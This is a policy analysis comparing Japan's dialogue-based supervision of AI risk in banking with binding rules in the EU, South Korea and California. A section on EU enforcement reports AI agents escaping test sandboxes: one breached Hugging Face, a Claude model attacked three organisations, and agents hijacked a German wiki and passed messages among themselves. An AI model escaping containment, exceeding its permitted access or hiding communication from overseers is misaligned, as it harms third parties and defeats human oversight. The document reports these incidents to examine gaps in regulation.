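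The bank can still reduce the damage by having staff check important answers, or by limiting what an AI agent can do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the firm using a model should have the final say over specific actions such as payments, because the developer does not know the firm's contracts, approval rules or local regulators. Wang works for a company and uses the paper to promote a control method from earlier work, but the argument is sensible and supports the FSA's focus on banks. Wang also accepts that control over the most dangerous capabilities belongs with those who build and release the models.

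A bank's controls over its own AI do not restrict a model that criminals use. The model's developer could delay its release, limit who may use it or train it to refuse certain requests, whereas the bank can only strengthen its defences or close services. In June 2026 the chair of Japan's banking lobby said that banks might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced models seriously threatened the system (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026)).

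### How Japanese banks got Claude Mythos

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos and at first chose only the companies in Project Glasswing. On 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Katayama was still saying that she expected Japanese financial firms to get access.

*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that the Japanese government and major financial institutions secured access to Mythos before an announcement by Katayama in June. She said that Mizuho, MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui had become eligible to use advanced AI tools, including Google's. OpenAI also promised its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to a select number of Japanese banks. If these accounts are right, access to Mythos came 45 to 84 days after the model's announcement. Small regional banks, which have the fewest specialists, were not among the three banks Katayama named.

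Japanese ministers and banks had made their interest clear, so dialogue may have helped. But Anthropic also had its own reasons to agree, since large banks are valuable customers and Mythos was meant to help defenders. The American government's role in the decision is unclear.

The access was also not guaranteed. Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reported on 27 June that an export ban had suspended Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. It is uncertain whether Japanese banks lost access as a result. Export controls are normally set by the exporter's own government, here the United States, so even a developer that wants to supply Japan may not be free to do so.

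If Anthropic had refused, the FSA could have asked again or raised the matter with American officials. The FSA had no power to order a sale, and the AI Promotion Act's duty to cooperate covers government measures, not a bank's wish to buy a product. Threatening to keep Claude out of Japanese banks would have made little sense when the banks wanted more access to it.

A refusal would have put banks at a disadvantage, but the FSA would still have had other ways to protect them. It could have encouraged them to use rival products, such as those from OpenAI and Google. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that spoke at the Forum, launched Fugu that week in June as an alternative to the suspended models. Fugu coordinates several existing models, and Sakana did not train a frontier model for it. Banks also benefit when a software maker with access to Mythos finds and patches a flaw in its own product.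 And the measures in the May 2026 request did not require Mythos.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects the connection between a customer's phone and a bank. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve without a secret key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say they "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

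On 2 December three American bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA urged those responsible for the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for this newer encryption. They issued their own statement three days after the agencies' announcement. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe it as coordinated with the American government after a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets.

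Japanese readers could learn of the American warning on the morning of 3 December from ITmedia NEWS's *米国家安全保障局（NSA）、耐量子暗号への移行を急ぐよう勧告 AIによる暗号研究の進展受け* (2026). It is unclear when the Japanese government learned of the weaknesses. Neither the companies' statement nor ITmedia NEWS's *AnthropicとOpenAIが共同声明 AIによる暗号の弱点発見は「差し迫った脅威ではない」としつつ自社のPQC移行を前倒し* (2026) mentions any notice to Japan, and the government does not appear to have said publicly what it knew. It may have had a private briefing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid.

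The length of any delay is also unknown, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The Korea Times' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in how data is protected* (2026) says only that they reported them to the American government "in recent months". If Japan first heard on 2 December, the noticing part of its response lag lasted months, and better dialogue with Japanese banks could not have shortened it, because the banks did not know either.

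The companies had a good reason for secrecy. Each additional government that knows about a weakness makes a leak more likely, and even a hint about which algorithm is affected could help an attacker find it. But the FSA now has to advise banks without knowing how serious the problem is. According to CRYPTREC, the Japanese government's project for evaluating cryptography, the government decided in November 2025 to move its systems to post-quantum cryptography by around 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own in the first half of 2027, about eight years earlier.

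This does not mean that every Japanese bank must finish by 2027. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat, and a rushed change could break payment systems. But criminals can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later if they find a way, so how soon a bank must finish to be safe depends on details that the companies and the American government control. A bank's own cryptographers could not work out the date from the public statements.

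### What Japan can ask of developers

Japan can ask developers for information under the AI Promotion Act, though for now they can decline without penalty. Two other channels are more specific to advanced AI.

The Japan AI Safety Institute can test models if developers agree, and it publishes guides to safety evaluation. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with it in October 2025. The institute also advises the government. On 26 October 2026 the prime minister told ministries to draw on its expertise when they used powerful AI to look for flaws in their own systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸).

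Japan's institute cannot compel a developer to change anything. If it found that a new model could help an amateur break into a bank, it could warn the developer and advise ministers, but it could not order a delay. A developer could also decline to provide the model before release, and the institute would then get access no earlier than criminals. This is not unusual, as Schwab and colleagues found that almost all the evaluation bodies in their study lacked the power to act on what they discovered.

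The other channel is the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in 2023 when it chaired the G7. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing for risks before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD began collecting reports from companies on how they apply the code. Its questionnaire has seven parts, on subjects such as how a company identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents.

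About 20 organisations reported in the first round. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not take part. The OECD publishes the reports without verifying them.

These reports give the FSA useful background, such as whether a developer says it tests models for hacking skills and who in the company approves a release. But they describe general practices, so the FSA would not have learned from them about Mythos or the weaknesses in cryptography.

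Japanese officials have direct contact with some developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, through the cyber working group. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered questions from the ruling party about AI-enabled cyberattacks, as 日本時事新聞 reported. Dialogue therefore reaches several of the most important developers, but it remains unclear whether they will do something costly because Japan asks.

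### How developers have kept voluntary commitments

The longest record comes from the United States. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and transparency. Eight more joined that September, and Apple became the 16th in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

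Some of the 16 companies build no frontier models, so low scores matter less for them. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a company might guard its weights well and still score low because it keeps the details secret to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders who cannot tell good security from bad have no basis for relying on the promise. MIT Technology Review had reached a similar conclusion in July 2024, a year after the first commitments. It credited the commitments with better safety testing and more work on marking AI-generated content, but found no meaningful transparency or accountability.

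A developer can also withdraw a commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safety measures the company would need before it trained or released more capable models, and committed it to pause if those measures were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be no safer.

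That argument may be correct, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But the promise lasted less than two and a half years and ended when the company judged that keeping it no longer made sense. A supervisor in Tokyo that had relied on the pause in its planning would have had no say in the decision.

Outside assessment can make such promises more credible. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

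This case is encouraging in one respect, because a company let in an outsider that then publicly contradicted it. The FSA would also struggle to learn from banks that a developer's progress had doubled in speed, which it would need to know to decide how often to revise its advice. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Japan could ask to see the full version, but Anthropic would have no duty to provide it, whereas a bank that withheld evidence from an FSA inspector without good reason would be breaking the law.

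### Whether access to the market is enough

Supporters of dialogue can reply that developers cooperate because they want customers and trust. Japan is a large market, and its cautious banks will hesitate to use a model from a company their supervisor distrusts. The NEC partnership, the access to Mythos and Clark's appearance all fit this account. In a November 2026 interview with Toyo Keizai Online, Taira Masaaki, who heads the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters, said the government could now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happened.

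The reply is convincing for cooperation that also helps sell the product. A developer gains from answering a bank's questions about data protection or helping the bank find flaws in its software. It gains much less from telling Japan about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, and may lose if the news leaks or delays the launch. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI reported quickly to their home government. There is no public sign that they treated Japan similarly, even though they want Japanese customers.

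Schwab and colleagues discuss another difficulty, which others have raised about European rules. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give more detailed documentation to customers in countries with strict rules. The opposite view is that safety measures built into a model are expensive to vary, so strict demands in one large market benefit users elsewhere. If so, Japanese banks might be safer, but because of another government's requirements rather than Japan's dialogue-based supervision.

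Japan also cannot use market access to influence developers that do not need Japanese customers. Once a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take them back, and criminals can use the model even if no Japanese bank buys from the company. Katayama had such models in mind when she doubted that governments could restrict access.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer can do little about how companies build models and should concentrate on how people use them. For the FSA, this would mean using its authority over banks to influence their suppliers. It could state in its supervisory guidelines that a bank should make AI central to an important service only if the supplier agrees by contract to give notice of major model changes, report serious faults within a fixed time and answer the FSA's questions. A small bank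 could not get these terms from Anthropic or Amazon on its own, but the whole industry might if it asked for them together.

The Prime Minister's Office recorded on 6 November that the prime minister had already asked officials to study what systems Japan needs to reduce supply chain risks for computer systems and equipment. Contract terms would fit into that work and give the FSA earlier news about the models that banks buy, but not about models still in testing or used only by attackers. In a June 2026 essay that Wang discusses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models should undergo technical testing and audits, and that those that fall short should be blocked from release. Neither a bank's contract nor the FSA could impose these requirements.

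## How binding regimes perform on the same measures

The seventh premise is that binding rules would do worse than dialogue. The European Union, South Korea and California now have AI statutes in force, so their regimes can be compared with the FSA's on speed, compliance, clarity, independence and reach. But their record is short. The European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and South Korea is not yet imposing fines under its AI law.

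### From proposal to enforcement

| Date | Step in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | Rules on high-risk uses begin, 16 months late |
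| August 2028 | Rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products begin, a year late |

The Commission waited more than five years from its 2021 proposal to its first powers over general-purpose models, which supports the premise that AI changes faster than legislation. The proposal had no separate rules for these models. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject urgent. Even counting from that release, the wait for enforcement powers was 44 months.

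The delays to the high-risk rules matter most to banks, because high-risk uses include software that scores a person's creditworthiness. The proposed delay depended on whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies had the statute but still lacked detailed documents on how to comply with it.

However, amending the Act was fairly quick. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) treats the Omnibus as settled law by August 2026, less than nine months after the proposal. Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit content about people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the proposal, which is about as long as the FSA took to revise a discussion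 paper.

California was faster still. Its legislature added the main safety provisions to SB 53, a law on frontier developers, in July 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. The legislature had a head start because much of the debate had already taken place over a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Still, SB 53, a short law about disclosure, took months rather than the years the EU needed for its long law about many kinds of AI.

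### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train.

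The AI Office within the Commission has sole authority to enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It can demand information, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

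The Act sets these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted the Code in 2024 and 2025 with extensive input from AI companies. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

### The agents that left their test environments

Incidents that happened before the Commission had its new powers became the first test of them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said the agent was its own. Models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*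 (2026) reports that the agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In a third case, which came to light in September, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts on it, passing messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September.

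The Commission first used its powers in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models, including how they prevent theft and how much access they give outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies, but said the Commission had left some developers out because it was already in close dialogue with them.

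The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to an earlier Euronews story cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering. In Japan, some businesses refused to cooperate with similar inquiries under the AI Promotion Act, and the government had no further step it could take.

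By 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The EU has so far shown that it can ask questions quickly, but the response lag ends only when companies change what they do, and there is no public sign that either company has changed its testing because of anything the Commission did.

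### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said an unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If the exemption covers that model, a company could let a dangerous agent loose on the internet without breaching the duties most relevant to such agents.

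But the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that another of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the exemption covers only what happens before any deployment, so it may no longer apply once a company uses a model for its own work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the duties on the riskiest models continue throughout a model's life. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

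Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). No court has ruled on the question. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model already on sale than for one that never left the laboratory, where dangerous abilities first appear.

The wiki case also exposed problems with incident reporting. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code gives them five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice, and outside researchers found the agents before any authority did.

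Even so, the EU is ahead of Japan on this measure. Both began with voluntary cooperation and received inadequate answers from some companies, but only the Commission could then require an answer.

### South Korea's AI law and its bank inspections

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Companies that provide AI for "high-impact" uses, such as loan decisions, must manage the risks and have a person oversee the system. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), a trivial amount for a large bank. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so nobody can yet tell whether the threat of fines changes what companies do.

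The Act played no visible part in South Korea's response to the cyberattacks of autumn 2026. The country relied instead on financial law, mainly the Electronic Financial Transactions Act, which requires firms to keep their systems secure and lets the authorities inspect them.

Korean officials had also tried dialogue. On 10 June the chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), which makes financial policy, discussed threats from frontier AI with the heads of five large financial groups (FSC, *FSC Chairman Holds Meeting with Financial Holding Companies*, 2026). On 9 September the Financial Supervisory Service, which carries out inspections, summoned security chiefs to a meeting. Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026) reports that 16 major firms and several associations attended. The authorities learned of the first data leak three weeks later, on 30 September.

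Regulators then told firms to finish their own security inspections promptly and report the results, according to Claims Journal's *Korea Orders Security Checks After Finance-Sector Data Leaks* (2026). By 8 October, the regulators had results for 555 firms across 12 areas of security. Much of the work was probably self-inspection, given how many firms were covered so quickly. Common problems at the 130 firms with failings included missing patches, poor oversight of software that its maker no longer supports, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026).

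The Korean case is poor evidence that binding rules secure compliance. Almost a quarter of the firms fell short on basic precautions, even though they had a legal duty to be secure, a supervisor that could inspect them and repeated warnings after earlier breaches. The FSC's secretary general called this "deeply troubling". The FSA asked Japanese banks for many of the same precautions in May, but it is unclear whether they did better or worse than the Korean firms.

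At least the Korean authorities and the public know about these failings. The authorities collected results firm by firm, so they could see that the failings were more common among electronic payment companies and online lending platforms. Those two groups later made up 14 of the 37 firms that had reported breaches by 3 November, according to *한달 새 37곳 뚫렸다···금융당국, 全 금융권 '보안·내부통제' 점검* (김, 2026). A supervisor with such data can inspect the weakest firms first.

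On 5 November the FSC announced security checks at about 580 firms, including cryptocurrency businesses. It told chief executives to set up emergency teams at once (류, 2026, *이억원 금융위원장 “금융사 CEO, 비상대응반 즉시 꾸려라”…580곳 보안 전수점검 극약처방*). The FSC chairman warned that the authorities would hold executives to account for serious negligence. Press reports differ on whether the checks were due to end in November or at the end of the year.

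Information published quickly can be wrong. In October the authorities said that the leaked data included names and resident registration numbers, which Koreans use as proof of identity. In November they said it did not, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). Customers needed to know which statement was right to judge their risk of fraud. Still, early figures that need correcting are more useful than none, provided the authorities explain the correction.

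### Clarity under a statute

A statute can be as vague as a discussion paper. The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the riskiest models, a standard that leaves open which measures are enough. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the Act does not state explicitly whether the duties to assess risk extend to models a company uses only internally.

The consequences of a breach are clearer than in Japan, because a developer knows who can fine it, how much and for what. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission must conduct a case that may end in a fine, including the developer's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. These requirements make investigations fairer but slower. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation's text.

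On credit decisions, the EU Act will go further than the Discussion Paper. Anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system will be able to demand a clear explanation of its role in the decision. Japanese law gives no such right to the shop owner whose loan application an AI model scored too low. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so for now a shop owner in Europe must rely on data protection law.

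Precise wording can also leave gaps. Under SB 53, loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in at another company that hurts nobody may fall outside that category. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report.

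### Independence under a statute

The EU has built more independent advice into its system than the FSA has. A Scientific Panel of 60 experts, most of them academics, advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission publishes the experts' declarations of interest. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. A separate forum provides advice from industry, universities and civil society. The AI Office also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so it does not depend only on what companies choose to tell it.

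An office with the right to test AI models still needs enough staff who can do it, and developers pay such people far more. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

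Industry influences binding rules too. AI companies helped shape the Code that now guides how the AI Office judges them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and four months later the Commission proposed delaying part of it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is suggestive of capture, since policy moved towards what industry had asked for. But the missing technical standards were a genuine reason for delay, and the duties on frontier developers went ahead on time.

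The delay was also public. Lawmakers debated and voted on a published proposal, whereas outsiders cannot see what the FSA's cyber working group considered and rejected.

South Korea's FSC met on 5 November with industry associations and public bodies, much like those in the Japanese working group. But the FSC also published the scale of the failings, which the associations would presumably have preferred to keep private.

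### Reaching suppliers and developers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses the problem that a bank's suppliers hold no licence that its supervisor could revoke. A bank must give first notice of a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of discovering it. Its contracts for important services must give the bank and its supervisor rights to inspect the supplier, and must require the supplier to help when something goes wrong. A small bank can therefore tell a cloud company that the law requires these terms.

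DORA also lets European financial authorities designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Japan's NTT Data. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and demand documents from them, and a supplier that does not cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for six months.

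If the inspectors find a weakness, however, they issue recommendations. The supplier can refuse to follow them but must explain why, and as a last resort a bank's own supervisor can order the bank to stop using the service. DORA thus requires suppliers to provide information but advises them on what to fix. It covers the companies that run banks' systems and has little effect on a model that only criminals use.

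SB 53 directly regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally, an area where the EU's authority is disputed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

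The FSA can read what developers publish under SB 53, but it has no right to see the confidential reports they send to California. If a developer warned the state about a model that could drain bank accounts, the FSA would learn of it only if the state, the US federal government or the developer chose to share the warning.

Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they examined outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. Most binding rules on AI still apply to the companies that use it.

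### Dialogue with a penalty behind it

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) calls technical dialogue with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission also said that one important thing would stay the same when it gained those powers.

Australia's financial regulators also combine binding rules with dialogue. In June and July 2026 they held nine roundtables on the threat from frontier AI, with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, far more than took part in the Japanese working group. *ASIC, APRA urge finance sector to demonstrate AI threat response* (Vucago, 2026) reports that more advanced firms shared practical lessons with others. The resulting advice to patch promptly, control who can log in and test recovery plans resembles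 the FSA's May request.

That advice rests on binding standards from APRA, the regulator of Australian banks and insurers. Under its information security standard, a firm must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and a serious weakness it cannot fix promptly within ten business days of discovering it. The second requirement lets the regulator learn of weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

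In *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the general theory of such arrangements, picturing enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If a firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then seeks a criminal one, and at the narrow top suspends or withdraws the licence. When the firm cooperates again, the regulator moves back down. Most cases stay at the base because firms know the upper levels exist.

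The middle levels matter because a threat has to be believable. Suppose replacing old software would cost a bank 100 million yen. If the only penalty is losing its licence, worth 50 billion yen, the bank may put the chance of that at one in a thousand. Its expected loss from doing nothing is then 50 million yen (50 billion × 0.001), so delay is cheaper. A 20% chance of a 1 billion yen fine would raise the expected loss to 200 million yen, and the bank would replace the software.

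The FSA has such a pyramid for banks, with business improvement orders in the middle. Japan so far has only the base of one for frontier developers. The planned revision of the AI Promotion Act would add upper levels for the most dangerous models.

One limit of the theory is that a regulator should not start with persuasion when the first failure could be catastrophic, because punishment may come too late. The pyramid also assumes that the regulator can see whether a firm has responded. South Korea met that condition by collecting results from each firm, but the FSA has published nothing to show that it did the same after May.

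### A combined design for finance

Japan could put the parts of oversight that change slowly into law and leave the rest to dialogue. A short statute would require financial firms, and companies that supply AI for important financial services, to report serious AI incidents to the FSA within 24 hours and near misses once a month. They would also have to answer the FSA's requests for information. The statute would penalize hiding an incident or refusing to answer, but a firm that promptly reported a mistake would face no extra penalty for making it.

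FSA guidance, rather than the statute, would cover how to test a chatbot and how fast to install a patch. The FSA would revise the guidance every six months with firms, suppliers, independent researchers and a consumer organisation. The guidance would also define a near miss, so that the definition could be updated as AI changes.

Suppose a developer updates a model that 50 banks use for their chatbots, and in one conversation in 10,000 the updated model tells the customer that a risky investment fund is guaranteed. If each bank has 20,000 conversations a month, each would have about two such cases and might attribute them to chance. Across all 50 banks there would be about 100. Even if the banks noticed and reported only a quarter of them, the FSA would receive 25 similar reports in a month, all dating from the same update.

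The FSA would then require the developer to explain what it had changed. Meanwhile it would bring the banks and their suppliers together, and they might agree that staff should answer any question about guarantees until the developer had fixed the model. Two weeks later the FSA would ask every bank whether its staff were now answering these questions. If nine of the 50 banks said no, it would call them. Any bank that went on misleading customers could expect a business improvement order.

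In this example, the problem is noticed sooner because of the law, and dialogue helps the FSA choose a remedy that banks can carry out. The answers to the follow-up question provide a measure of adoption, the part of the response lag missing from Japan's record. The consumer organisation might also ask who will compensate the customers who bought the fund.

### Objections to the combined design

For Japanese banks, most of this largely needs no new law, because they already report computer failures to the FSA, and the FSA can demand other reports under the Banking Act. The statute would add more for near misses and for suppliers, whom the FSA can now question only when it considers this particularly necessary.

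Legal duties might also make firms less frank. An engineer who would admit a fault informally may say nothing once lawyers have to approve each report. American aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. If pilots report their own unintentional mistakes to it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Banks might remain more guarded than pilots, because they could lose customers if a report leaked.

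Reporting is also a burden. A small cooperative bank might need half a day for each report, and the FSA could receive thousands that nobody has time to read. A short form and a high threshold for urgent reports would help, but if the threshold is too high, the FSA would miss the small, scattered cases that made the chatbot fault visible.

The duty would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. A developer with no office in Japan could ignore a fine, and the FSA could then only tell banks to stop using its model. That would also hurt the banks, and small ones might have no good substitute. The duty would work better if Japan also copied DORA and required the contract terms suggested earlier for banks' suppliers. Japan would still need its planned law on advanced AI, or cooperation with developers' home governments, to cover models in testing or used only by attackers.

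Finally, a duty to report security failings would not have made the Korean firms install their missing updates, since they were already under a legal duty to be secure. Under the design, the FSA would learn sooner which firms were weak, but it would still have to act on that information.

### Japan, the European Union and South Korea on the five questions

| Question | Japan | European Union | South Korea |
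|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cyber request 45 days after the announcement of Mythos; Discussion Paper revised after 12 months | More than five years to gain powers over general-purpose models; first formal requests within four weeks of gaining them | Results from 555 financial firms eight days after the first known leak |
| Compliance | Unknown for the May request; better evidence where the FSA put advice into supervisory guidelines | Most relevant developers signed the Code; no finding yet on whether any broke the Act | 130 of 555 firms had security failings despite a legal duty and repeated warnings |
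| Clarity | Concrete examples, but no statement of what would satisfy the FSA | Clear penalties and some clear deadlines; coverage of models in testing in dispute | Security checks in 12 defined areas; the AI Framework Act untested |
| Independence | Firms supply most of the information; no consumer organisation in the Forum or the working group | Independent expert panel and power to test models; few staff, and industry helped shape the Code | Regulator published firms' failings; its November meeting was with industry and public bodies |
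| Reach | Strong over licensed firms, limited over their suppliers, voluntary for developers | Developers that sell in the EU, and 19 critical suppliers to finance | Strong over financial firms; no fines under the AI Framework Act before 2027 |
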